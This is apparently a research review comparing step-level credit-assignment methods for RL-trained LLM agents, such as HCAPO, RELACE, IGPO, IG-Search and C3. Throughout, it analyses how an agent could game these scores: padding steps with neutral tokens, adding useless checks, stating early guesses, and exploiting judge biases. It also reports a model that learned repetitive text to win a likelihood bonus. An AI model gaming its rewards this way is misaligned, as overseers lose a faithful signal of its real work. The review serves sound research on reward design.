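Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on WebShop, a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, HCAPO raised the success rate from 66.1% under GRPO to 73.8% on WebShop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld rose with the weight of the hindsight term: weights of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 gave 72.8%, 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%.

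The added term helps, but it's less clear that hindsight is the reason. GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) uses no hindsight, and instead finds steps that different runs took from the same state and compares how those runs turned out. It reached 72.8% on WebShop and 90.8% on ALFWorld. Both scores are within about a point of HCAPO's, and that gap is well inside the variation between training runs. Turning off HCAPO's added term also turns off its discount, so the experiment with different weights can't separate the effect of hindsight from that of the discount. A comparison with every hindsight weight set to 1 would separate them.

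On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps, compared with about 7.8 for GRPO. This is good evidence against the simplest worry, that the agent learns to add extra steps. But the discount may also explain the shorter runs, since a discount alone rewards short successful runs. Counting steps also can't detect stock phrasing within a step, where extra words carry no penalty.

Tan and colleagues also cite a falling share of "redundant actions" during training as evidence. They define an action as redundant if its hindsight score is 0.9 or lower, with the temperature set to 1. This is circular, because training pushes the policy towards actions that score well on the same measure. By this definition, the lookup is redundant because it scores 0.5, but a check that scores 0.91 is not. The falling share shows that the agent's steps became more predictable, but not that fewer of them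 were useless.

The scores appear to miss some important steps. Tan and colleagues observed that in ALFWorld, the model readily recognized the final cleaning action as useful but sometimes gave low scores to steps the cleaning depended on, such as going somewhere or opening something. To fix this, they averaged each step's credit with that of the next step. The success rate rose from 91.4% to 96.9% with the larger model but barely changed with the smaller one. Researchers have since tried executed replay, which is a more direct test of such scores.

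### When training rewards likelihood directly

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that rewarded likelihood itself. The models were trained to answer requests under constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The program does not check whether the response answers the request. Yoon and colleagues tried to fix this with a bonus for text to which a frozen copy of the original model assigned a high probability, given the request alone. The bonus was 0.1 times the exponential of the average log-probability per token. Apart from the factor of 0.1, this is the formula for HCAPO's hindsight score with a temperature of 1.

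Qwen3-1.7B, the small model tested, learned to write long, repetitive text. Its average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while an LLM judge's average rating of its responses, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences dropped from 0.713 to 0.177. Going by the averages, the bonus that encouraged this rose only from about 0.02 to about 0.05, while the constraint reward could be as high as 1.

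Training on the constraints alone, without the bonus, also cut quality, to 2.16, because responses became very short, averaging 152 tokens. With the bonus, the model repeated itself instead. Giving a fixed bonus within a range of likelihoods and no reward at all above that range kept quality at 4.01. Without the upper limit, quality fell to 3.51.

HCAPO should be safer than this setting for two reasons. Yoon and colleagues added their bonus to the reward for a whole response, so the model gained by making all its text more predictable. HCAPO compares steps within a run, so an equal rise across all steps cancels out. Its environments also check whether the agent finished the task, while a repetitive response could still pass their constraint checker. Their experiment is better evidence about wording than about extra steps. Where stock phrases don't harm success, HCAPO is also vulnerable to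 text that raises the average probability per token.

### RELACE: putting the prior back

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) points out that HCAPO never measures the prior, and adds a pass to measure it. It scores each step twice with the same model, once in the step's original context and once with the run's final observation added to the prompt. It divides the second score by the first, then divides that ratio by the run's average ratio. With correct probabilities, the ratios in the example are 2, 1 and 1. Their average is 1.33, so the lookup gets 1.5 and the other two steps get 0.75 each.

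A stock phrase that is likely in both contexts contributes a ratio of 1, so it gains no advantage from being predictable. RELACE then multiplies the weights by the discounted reward, as HCAPO does, and compares the results among steps that different runs took from the same state.

An experiment on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model supports the change. GiGPO succeeded 73.8% of the time. Weighting its rewards by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8%, and weighting them by the full ratio gave 79.4%. The gaps are not much larger than the variation between training runs, but they are in the direction the theory predicts.

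RELACE still averages over tokens, so an agent can game it in a different way, by padding a step with neutral text. Suppose the lookup's ratio of 2 comes from one decisive token. If the agent adds nine tokens that the outcome makes neither more nor less likely, the step's ratio falls to the tenth root of 2, about 1.07. Padding doesn't help a useless step, but it moves a harmful step's low ratio up towards 1, so an agent could use it to make its mistakes look less bad.

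A deeper problem is that adding the outcome to a prompt may not give anything close to a true hindsight probability. Knowing the outcome can only help in guessing what the agent did, so on average a true hindsight probability is at least as high as the prior. In Chakrabarti and Indurthi's training records, however, the score with the outcome in the prompt was much lower, averaging 0.241 over the first ten training steps, while the score for actions in their original context averaged 0.921 over the first fifty. The unfamiliar prompt probably lowered the scores of everything the agent had written. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for HCAPO. Dividing by the run's average removes any drop that affects all steps equally, but the new prompt may lower some steps' scores more than others, and that difference would be mistaken for credit.

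By the end of training, the hindsight score had risen to 0.785. Chakrabarti and Indurthi interpret this as the agent's actions becoming more compatible with the outcomes, but the model may simply have become more used to the text. They seem right to describe their weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

### HISR: a hindsight model that sees everything else

In *HISR*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) return to the original plan of training a separate hindsight model. They blank out one action at a time and train the model to restore it from the rest of the trajectory, including what happened afterwards. They then divide the hindsight model's probability for the action by the policy's probability, averaging over tokens as in RELACE.

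Dividing by the policy's probability removes the reward for stock phrases. If the policy makes a phrase more likely, the ratio falls, because the hindsight model's probability for that phrase stays fixed. Lu and colleagues freeze the hindsight model before reinforcement learning begins, which they list as a limitation because the model may no longer fit the agent's later behaviour.

But conditioning on the rest of the trajectory brings back the problem COCOA was meant to solve. In one of HISR's ALFWorld runs, the agent opens a fridge and the next observation states that the fridge is open, so a reader could infer the action whether or not it helped. When later text fully reveals an action, the ratio is 1 divided by the action's prior probability, which measures only how surprising the action was. The lookup gets a high ratio of 4, but so would any other unusual step. If the policy performed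 the check only one time in ten, the check would get a ratio of 10 and skipping it would get 1.11. HISR could therefore encourage useless steps that are rare and that later text reveals. RELACE has a milder form of this weakness if the outcome in its prompt includes the agent's final answer, because the answer can mention the check.

HISR also adds ratios. GPT-4o divides each run into segments, one per subgoal, and a segment's importance is the sum of its steps' ratios. A useless step has a true ratio of 1, so it still adds to the total. A segment with only the lookup would have an importance of 2, and including the search and the check would raise it to 4. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o tends to put several failed attempts at the same subgoal into one segment, so repeated attempts could increase a segment's weight. HISR multiplies the importance by a separate learned reward for the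 segment, which limits the effect of this extra weight if the reward is accurate.

Removing the hindsight weights lowered success on ALFWorld from 83.6% to 80.6%, and the score on WebShop from 69.1 to 63.7. The last part of a run received 66.3% of the total learned reward, and the weights moved some credit to earlier parts. This shift may be one reason the weights improved results, and it has little to do with finding the steps that mattered. A simpler rule that favoured early parts might have produced some of the same improvement.

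### GraphHCA: estimating the chance of success instead

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids action probabilities. Instead, it uses Bayes' rule to score a step from the chances of success before and after the action. If each action leads to a single known next state, these are the chances of success from the current state and the next one, and the method can estimate both from the runs it already has.

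GraphHCA pools all runs of a task into a graph and merges identical states. It gives successful endings a value of 1 and failed endings 0, and then works out the value Φ of every other state:

Φ(s) = 0.95 × average of Φ over the states that followed s

The average weights each route by how often the agent took it. The factor of 0.95 penalizes detours and guarantees a unique solution when the graph contains loops. A step's credit is log Φ(next state) − log Φ(current state), which is the logarithm of the hindsight ratio. Without the discount, the lookup gets log 2 = 0.69 and the other two steps get 0.

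The calculation doesn't use a step's wording, so stock phrases and confident claims can't raise its credit. The discount makes a useless detour slightly worse than no detour. After the lookup, answering at once has a value of 0.9, while the check leads to a state worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. GraphHCA then standardizes credit among steps that left the same state. If checking and answering were the only options, this would turn even that small difference into a large penalty for the check. Standardizing also magnifies chance differences when only a few runs pass through a state.

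Zhu and colleagues report 96.9% success on ALFWorld and 82.4% on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, and the graph calculations took 0.062% of each training iteration's time. RELACE reached 97.7% and 82.3%. Both papers list HCAPO's original results of 91.4% and 73.8% beside newer GRPO results that cast doubt on part of HCAPO's gain. With the same model, GRPO reached 75.4% on WebShop in Zhu and colleagues' comparison and 75.0% in the one that Chakrabarti and Indurthi use, both higher than HCAPO's 73.8%. HCAPO still leads on ALFWorld, where GRPO reached only 73.4% and 83.3% in the two comparisons.

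GraphHCA's resistance to wording depends on states repeating. Household simulators and online stores have a limited number of states, so different runs often pass through the same one. A research agent that reads web pages and writes long notes may never revisit a state, especially if the notes count as part of the state. GraphHCA gives no step-level credit at a state that only one step left, so on such tasks it reduces to GRPO, and the check again gets the same score as the lookup.

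## Scoring a step with the correct answer in hand

Developers usually know the correct answers to their training questions, so a step score can use the answer as well as the final grade. One way is to show an LLM judge the answer and the finished run and ask which steps helped. Another is to measure how much each step raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Both methods can credit a useful step in a run that fails. But both scores depend partly on text the agent writes, so the agent has some influence over them.

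### Judges that read the finished run

*CriticSearch* (2025) trains search agents with a judge. Jung and colleagues describe the judge as a language model that stays fixed during training, reads the completed run and the reference answer, and evaluates each search. The method turns these judgments into feedback for each turn.

In the worked example, a judge can notice that the web search returned a fact the agent already had and that the agent never used the result of the check, so a careful judge would credit only the lookup. The case studies in *CriticSearch* describe trained agents that write concise queries and rarely repeat themselves, but a few sample runs are weak evidence.

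The judge can't see how the run would have gone without a step. Zhang proves that it can be impossible to tell from a log even whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between tools A and B using a cue that the log doesn't record. It picks each tool half the time, and every run succeeds. Perhaps A always works and B works only in the cases where the agent chose it, so choosing A over B raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Or perhaps B always works and A works only in the cases where the agent chose it, so choosing A lowers the chance by the same amount. Both possibilities produce the same log, and knowing the correct answer doesn't help the judge tell them apart. This exact problem requires a hidden cue, which may be uncommon when the log contains everything the agent read. But even with a complete log, a judge that reads one run has to guess what the alternatives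 would have led to.

Knowing the answer can also lead a judge to overrate the check. Suppose the judge gives +1 to a check that "confirms" a correct answer and −1 to one that "confirms" a wrong answer, so the grade depends only on whether the answer is correct. After the lookup the agent is right 90% of the time, so the check earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, even though it changes nothing. If the judge grades only tool calls, answering without the check earns no such credit, so training favours the check.

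### How wording can sway a judge

*C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested judges on 450 mathematical solutions in which human raters had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the previous ones. The judges read the solution up to that step and said whether the step followed.

GPT-4.1 accepted 17.3% of the faulty steps, o4-mini 8.0% and DeepSeek-V3.1 5.3%. DeepSeek's low figure came partly from a tendency to reject steps, since it also rejected 29.6% of the sound ones. When the judges had to find the faulty step in a complete solution, they identified it only 56% to 68% of the time. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions. These results are discouraging for step scoring, which needs a judge to identify the step that deserves credit or blame.

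The judges were also poor at noticing gaps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps and asked the judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. Their average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3, while a reference grader that could see the missing steps gave 2.2. The reference grader was itself a model, GPT-4.1, so the exact size of the error is uncertain.

The faulty steps that o4-mini accepted contained more procedural language, such as "let", "substitute" and "just need", and less concrete mathematics than those it caught. When an agent writes that it will "verify the date to make sure the answer is right", that is procedural language too, and it gives a judge little to check. The finding is only a correlation, though, and all three judges date from 2025. The test also covers whether a step is valid, whereas a credit score has to measure whether it was useful. The check in the worked example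 could be logically valid and still contribute nothing.

A reference answer gives an agent something else to imitate. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare pairs of responses. Adding a reference answer raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 69.2% to 74.0%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the weaker response in each pair to exploit the judge's reference, with limits meant to preserve the response's meaning. On these pairs, the reference lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. In a related test on mathematics, stock phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be" swayed judges when the reference used a similar style. An agent in training never sees the reference answers, but it could learn their typical style over thousands of graded runs.

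Judges sometimes give credit for work an agent did not do. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 42 models on 233 agent tasks. In pilot experiments, their judge gave positive scores to empty outputs, to runs with no substantive actions and to runs that lacked a required file. For the full benchmark, mechanical rules flagged suspicious scores, and a second judge from a different model family compared each flagged score with the evidence.

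This audit removed 143 positive scores from 9,218 runs, or 1.6%. The rate among the judge's scores must be higher, because programs alone graded some of the tasks. The rules may also miss subtler cases. The audit covered scores for whole tasks, but the same remedy applies to scores for steps. For instance, a program could flag a check whose result never appears again in the run.

### Hindsight bias

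People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. A judge with the same bias would see every step of a successful run as a sensible move towards success. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested recent models for this bias using 90 everyday situations. The models estimated the probability of an outcome in advance. In separate conversations, they were told the outcome and had to reconstruct the forecast they would have made without knowing it.

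GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all erred slightly in the opposite direction. Their reconstructed forecasts were lower than their real ones, perhaps because they overcorrected. Leaving out the instruction to ignore the outcome raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 percentage points and those of Gemini's high setting by 0.9. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one also shifted Gemini's high setting 4.5 points towards hindsight bias.

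Other researchers report a bias closer to the human one. Jhang cites work in which models' judgments shifted with the outcome when they compared clinical timelines. The bias therefore seems to depend on the model and the wording of the request. Step judges are closer to the condition without the instruction, since developers give them the outcome so that they will use it. Nobody has shown that the small shifts in Jhang's experiment carry over to grading an agent's steps.

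### Rewarding a rise in the answer's probability

IGPO (Information Gain-based Policy Optimization) scores turns without a judge. After each turn, it measures the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer and rewards the turn for any increase. *A²TGPO* (2026), which builds on IGPO, describes the measurement as a single extra pass over the answer's words, averaged so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The last turn receives the ordinary outcome reward instead.

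If p_t is the probability of the correct answer after turn t, the reward for the turn is

g_t = log p_t − log p_(t−1)

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, describe IGPO's reward in this logarithmic form, while *A²TGPO* describes a change in the probability itself. In either form, the rewards telescope. Over a run of T turns, with the answer in the last one, they add up to

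[log p₁ − log p₀] + [log p₂ − log p₁] + … + [log p_(T−1) − log p_(T−2)] = log p_(T−1) − log p₀

Every intermediate probability cancels, so splitting a search into five parts earns nothing extra.

IGPO's step scoring is potential-based shaping with the log-probability of the correct answer as the potential, except that IGPO never subtracts the final potential. The agent is therefore also rewarded for making the correct answer look likely just before it answers.

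This second goal usually agrees with the first. But suppose one way of searching always leaves the probability p at 0.5, while another leaves it at 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The average of log p is −0.69 for the steady method and −1.20 for the risky one, so the steady method earns a higher extra reward on average, even though both give the right answer half the time.

In the worked example, the probability of the correct answer is 0.2 before the lookup and 0.9 after it. (The starting figure is 0.2 and not 0.45 because the measurement asks what the model would answer now, without any further searching.)

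| Step | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in log-probability | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | 0.2 | 0.9 | log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 | 0.45 |
| Web search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Check" that leaves the probability alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Check" that writes out the correct answer | 0.9 | 0.95 | log(0.95/0.9) = 0.05 | 0 |

This result is better than HCAPO's because the lookup gets nearly all the credit. However, the score can miss the value of preparation. If the agent first had to find out which database to use, that step might leave the answer's probability at 0.2 and so score zero. Crediting each step with the sum of later rewards as well as its own score fixes this, because the preparation then shares in the lookup's gain.

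Runs that end in a wrong answer can still have a large total gain. *CIGPO* (2026), a variant for agents that read evidence over several turns, reports the total gain in 3,972 runs. It averaged 4.06 for runs with a correct answer and 2.10 for runs with a wrong answer in a valid format. In some of the runs with wrong answers, the agent presumably found good evidence but misused it, so its searches deserved credit. The comparison also mixes easy and hard questions, and easier questions may produce larger gains.

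### Stating a guess early

The last row of the table suggests that an agent could make the correct answer more probable just by writing it down, since the model tends to repeat what it has already written. But the agent doesn't know which answer is correct, and a wrong guess makes the correct answer less probable.

Suppose the agent guesses before doing any research, when the correct answer has a probability of 0.2. A right guess raises this to 0.8 and scores log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, while a wrong guess lowers it to 0.05 and scores −1.39. The guess is right only 20% of the time, so its average score is −0.83. (These figures keep the average probability at 0.2, since writing down a guess gives the model no new information.) If the agent later does the lookup and reaches 0.9 whatever it guessed, the later scores offset the difference and the total is the same either way.

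The check in the table also has a slightly negative average score. It writes the correct answer 90% of the time and scores 0.05. If it writes a wrong answer the other 10% of the time and the probability falls to 0.45, it scores −0.69. The average is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.69 = −0.02. With plain probabilities instead of logarithms, the average would be exactly zero.

This protection depends on the method counting losses in full and on the measured probability matching the agent's real chance of success. If only gains counted, a check would score about +0.05 on average. The measured probability may not match the real chance, because the single pass over the answer's words leaves out the reasoning that an agent would normally write before answering.

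Suppose that, without this reasoning, the correct answer has a probability of 0.6, although the agent would eventually be right 90% of the time. A check that writes the reasoning out might raise the probability to 0.95 when the agent is right and lower it to 0.3 when the agent is wrong. The check would receive an average reward of 0.34 without changing the success rate. Without the check, the agent would have done the same reasoning before its final answer, where IGPO gives no credit. Training would then encourage a separate turn of reasoning whether or not the agent needs one.

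### What per-turn normalization does

Some methods compare each step's score with scores from the same turn of other runs. They subtract the average for that turn and divide by its standard deviation. If the averages are m₁ and m₂ and the standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the first two rewards become

(log p₁ − log p₀ − m₁)/s₁ + (log p₂ − log p₁ − m₂)/s₂

The intermediate probability no longer cancels, because log p₁ now has a multiplier of 1/s₁ − 1/s₂. If scores vary less on the second turn than on the first, this multiplier is negative. The agent can then earn more by keeping the answer's probability low on the first turn and raising it on the second. Dividing every turn by the same number would preserve the cancellation.

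As under HCAPO, normalization also magnifies small scores. Suppose a quarter of the runs begin with the lookup, which earns 1.50, and the rest begin with something that earns nothing. Normalization gives the lookup +1.73. Suppose also that every run performs a check on the third turn, and half of the checks earn 0.05 by writing out the correct answer while the others earn nothing. After normalization, the checks that write out the answer get +1, which is more than half the lookup's score, although they originally earned 0.05 to the lookup's 1.50.

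Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, use this kind of normalization with a different score, which counts the pieces of required evidence that a search finds. The score counts only progress beyond the best point reached so far, so finding the same evidence again adds nothing. They acknowledge that the normalized score can oppose the outcome advantage.

### IG-Search: comparing with random documents

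Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, measure what the retrieved documents contribute, separately from what the agent wrote earlier. For each search:

1. They measure the log-probability of the correct answer with the real documents in place.
2. They replace those documents, and the agent's summary of them, with material from three random searches for other questions.
3. They subtract the average log-probability with the random material from the figure with the real documents.
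4. They add the result to the GRPO advantage, but only for the words of the search query.

In the worked example, the real lookup result gives a probability of 0.9, while random documents leave it at 0.2, so the lookup again earns 1.50. The web search earns nothing because the lookup's result remains in the transcript in both versions. An early guess also appears in both versions, so it earns no direct reward.

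A guess in the agent's summary could raise the score, because the comparison removes the summary along with the documents and the guess would appear only in the real version. The fourth step limits this effect by giving credit to the query, not to the words of the summary. Keeping the original summary in both versions would remove the problem, and it seems to lower accuracy very little. Liang and colleagues tried it and got an average accuracy of 42.8%, against 43.0% for their standard method.

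When they counted negative scores in full, the model began to avoid searching, so they multiply those scores by 0.1. They divide the credit by the length of the query, because otherwise the model wrote abnormally long queries to collect more credit. They also ignore scores between −0.5 and 0.5, a rule that would remove the 0.05 the check earned in the table.

Ignoring small scores also protects some sensible searches. For a question about when the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model already had the correct answer, 1889, but its search returned a relevant page that also mentioned 1887. The extra date lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer, so the search scored −0.24. Without the cutoff, training would have penalized a reasonable attempt to verify the date.

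Shrinking the losses biases the score towards risky searches. A search equally likely to score +1 and −1 provides no benefit on average, but after the adjustment it averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The trained agent doesn't seem to have exploited this by searching more. It averaged 1.3 searches on simple questions, compared with 2.0 for a similar method without the step score, and 2.4 on questions that need several facts, compared with 2.3.

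### Search-G1: did the agent need the evidence, and did it use it?

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search only if the final answer is correct, with a bonus that depends on two estimates. The first is reliance, the chance that the answer would change if the retrieved documents were removed. The second is necessity, the chance that the model could not have answered without searching. The bonus is proportional to their product, so it is large only when both are high. An agent gets little if it searches for something it already knows or ignores what it finds. A correct answer without any search earns a separate bonus, which is larger when the model is likely to know the answer.

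Applying both tests to every run would take a lot of compute, so Cheng and colleagues apply them to a sample and train two small predictors to estimate the results from the model's internal activity. These predictors become less accurate as the policy changes. After 150 training steps, predictors of reliance scored about 0.6 if left unchanged and nearly 0.9 if retrained, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

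In the worked example, the model fails 80% of the time without searching, so necessity is 0.8. If the agent does the lookup and answers from it, reliance is close to 1 and the run earns most of the bonus. The web search would then trigger a penalty for searching more than once, which doesn't grow with further searches. A check in which the agent writes out the answer could lower the bonus. The test deletes the documents but keeps the agent's reasoning, so the answer would remain there and the agent would appear not to have relied on the documents. The test would also penalize an agent for taking good notes. The problem seems small, since deleting the reasoning as well, or changing how the model generates its answer, left at least 93% of the test results the same.

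Combining the bonus with GRPO weakens the necessity test in some groups. Cheng and colleagues prove that when every run of a question is correct and has the same search penalty, any necessity above zero gives the same ranking and direction of credit. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even a tiny bonus. If the model almost certainly knew the answer but every run searched once anyway, training could still reward reliance on documents it didn't need. The necessity test works properly when some runs answer without searching.

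The test seems to help overall. On one benchmark of questions that need several facts, removing the test from the search bonus lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 36.8% to 34.7% and raised the average number of searches from 2.8 to 3.1.

### Do these rewards beat outcome-only training?

Two comparisons from 2026 give conflicting results for IGPO. Zhao and colleagues trained models with four methods in the same software, including Search-R1, which rewards only a correct final answer. Cheng and colleagues compared Search-G1 with many methods, including IGPO and a version of Search-R1 with a bonus for answering directly. The accuracy figures below are averages over each paper's question-answering benchmarks, while the search counts from Cheng and colleagues come from a single benchmark.

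| Comparison | Model and tool format | Accuracy, Search-R1 | Accuracy, IGPO | Searches, Search-R1 | Searches, IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, familiar format | 49.5% | 49.1% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, familiar format | 45.2% | 33.8% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, simple tags | 42.4% | 42.9% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simple tags | 39.6% | 38.1% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
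| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Base, simple tags | 45.5% | 29.7% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 23.9% | 30.0% | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.4% | 39.9% | 3.1 | 2.8 |

IGPO beat Search-R1 in only one of Zhao and colleagues' five settings, by half a point. They suggest that weaker models don't read the evidence well enough for the answer's probability to be informative, which would explain the base model's collapse. IGPO did better in a smaller test that left out 3,321 training questions whose supporting documents were missing from the standard Wikipedia collection. There it beat Search-R1 by 1.0 point in one version of the search environment and by 1.8 points in another.

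Cheng and colleagues found that IGPO clearly outperformed Search-R1 at both model sizes, averaged over four training runs. They had no obvious reason to favour IGPO, since both methods were competitors to their own. But the two papers report opposite results with the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the details of the setup must matter a great deal.

The papers also disagree about unnecessary searching. With Qwen3-8B in its familiar format, Zhao and colleagues found that 40% of the documents IGPO's agent retrieved overlapped with earlier ones, compared with 4% for Search-R1. They blame the separate reward for every search, which dominates when the answer is wrong. Telescoping should limit that reward, although a repeated document may still make the model a little more confident. In the table, IGPO searches more than Search-R1 in only two of the seven comparisons.

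IGPO's agents were more accurate, but they did not rely more on what they read. Cheng and colleagues altered a key fact in the documents behind correct answers and checked whether the agent still gave its original answer. The smaller model kept its original answer in 5.6% of cases with IGPO, 4.9% with Search-R1 and 3.4% with Search-G1. The order was the same with the larger model. The gap between IGPO and Search-R1 is small, but there is no sign here that rewarding the answer's probability makes agents use their evidence.

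The methods with extra controls did better than outcome rewards in their own papers' tests. Search-G1 averaged 31.8% with the smaller model and 42.3% with the larger one, beating IGPO in both cases. Removing the step score from IG-Search lowered its accuracy from 43.0% to 40.3%. Liang and colleagues did not include IGPO in their main comparison, so it isn't clear how much the random documents improve on the simpler score.

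Huang and colleagues provide the strongest support for giving credit to the right search. Their evidence score raised the average answer score from 51.3 to 54.3 out of 100, while the number of searches barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.55. When they shuffled the credit among searches from different runs, the answer score fell to 52.2, so roughly a third of the improvement remained even with the credit misplaced. Their method needs training questions with annotated evidence, which most developers don't have.

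Training on a judge's grades can also work well. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 grade whole runs on how well the evidence supported the answer, and agents trained on these grades beat Search-R1 on all four benchmarks at both model sizes. Human raters found Search-G1's answers both correct and supported by the evidence on 36.0% of 600 questions, compared with 35.5% for the agent trained on GPT-5's grades, a difference well within the margin of error.

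## Scoring a step by removing or replacing it

A counterfactual score can test a step's effect directly, without relying on a judge's opinion or on how probable the step's words look. But the score depends heavily on what replaces the step, and some versions reward an agent for making its work fragile.

The idea comes from research on teams of agents that share one reward. In 2001 Wolpert and Tumer proposed difference rewards, which give each agent the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if that agent had taken a fixed default action. They also proposed the aristocrat utility, which *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes as subtracting the average reward over the actions the agent might have taken, while everyone else's actions stay the same.

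Foerster and colleagues built on this in 2018 with COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent policy gradients). They trained a critic, a model that predicts the reward for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is the prediction for the action it took minus the average prediction over its possible actions. COMA is hard to apply to language agents because they have too many possible actions to list. Their later steps also respond to earlier ones, so holding the later steps fixed makes little sense.

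### Deleting a step or choosing again

Researchers now ask two different counterfactual questions about an agent's step:

- **Deletion:** How often would the run succeed without this step, if the rest of the run stayed as it was?
- **Replay:** How often would the run succeed if the policy chose again at this point and carried on from there?

In the worked example, they give different answers for the lookup.

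| Step | Success with the step | Success if deleted | Deletion score | Success if the policy chooses again | Replay score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Web search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "Check" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Deletion gives every step zero. Without the lookup, the agent still has the fact from the search, and without the search it still has the fact from the lookup. Deleting both would lower the chance of success to 0.2, but a method that deletes one step at a time never finds this out. (Shapley values are designed to split credit between steps that interact in this way.)

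Replay avoids the problem by returning to the moment before the lookup, when the agent had not yet searched and its chance of success was 0.45. Replay therefore gives the lookup its true advantage, as the exact hindsight ratio did.

A deletion score also depends on what the agent does later. If the agent answers after the lookup without searching, deleting the lookup lowers success from 0.9 to 0.2, for a score of 0.7. If the agent goes on to search in 60% of runs, as in the hindsight example, the lookup gets no credit in those runs, and its average deletion score falls to 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

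### Removing a whole agent

Li and colleagues apply deletion to a team of two language models in their method, CCPO (Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization). A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. The team makes four attempts at each problem, and the Solver makes four more alone. The Thinker's credit is the team's result minus the Solver's solo result.

Two results seem to conflict on whether this is biased. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result leaves the average update unchanged. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that deleting a message distorts its credit, even over many runs, because the agents that would have read the message now receive a different kind of input. But the distortion is the same for every message the Thinker might have written at that point, so it acts as a baseline.

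Both proofs can therefore be right. The joint result minus the solo result measures the value of having a Thinker at all, not the quality of a particular message. The difference matters when comparing credit across agents or across points in a run. Chen and colleagues measured the distortion on 150 mathematics problems with a team of three agents. Its size averaged about 0.16, in either direction, although some of that is probably sampling noise.

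CCPO then limits the Thinker's score to a fixed range and subtracts the average score of the four attempts at the same problem. The subtraction removes whatever the solo results have in common, so they contribute only chance variation. When answers are graded right or wrong, the Thinker should on average learn to prefer the same messages as it would under a shared reward, although some problems may carry more weight than others.

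Under GRPO, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on the MATH500 benchmark with all four models. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, it scored 15 points higher than the shared reward with one model and 12.5 points lower with another. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Running the alternative

Chen and colleagues' own method, C3, runs the alternatives instead of predicting them:

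1. At each point where an agent writes a message, C3 samples several alternative messages from the policy.
2. It restores the record up to that point, inserts one of the alternatives, and lets the remaining agents finish the task, once or several times.
3. An alternative's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives.

Chen and colleagues prove that this credit is unbiased if the written record (the "trace") contains everything that affects what happens next, except for randomness, which must be drawn afresh from the right distribution. The guarantee fails if anything else that matters is missing from the trace. For example, restoring a transcript doesn't restore a deleted file or unsend an email.

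For this reason, replay methods mostly work in controlled settings. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains software agents in environments that can fork, so it can copy the agent's working state at a chosen step and try a different action in the copy. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which diagnoses failed runs, uses simulated tools and excludes real ones with side effects.

Running alternative messages gave much better credit estimates than predicting their results. Chen and colleagues had both C3 and a trained critic rank four alternative messages, then compared the rankings with a reference based on 16 fresh runs of each message. C3 used four runs per message and reached a rank correlation of 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two such references. The critic, which had learned from the same kind of runs, reached 0.29. These results are for the first message in a team of two. C3's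 rankings were much less repeatable for the first message in longer chains.

C3 can also take less compute than ordinary training. Eight separate attempts by a team of two take 16 messages, while C3 produces eight attempts with 10 messages by sampling two first messages and continuing each one four times. In one comparison, C3 used 120 million training tokens, against 192 million for MAPPO, which relies on a critic, and 214 million for MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score.

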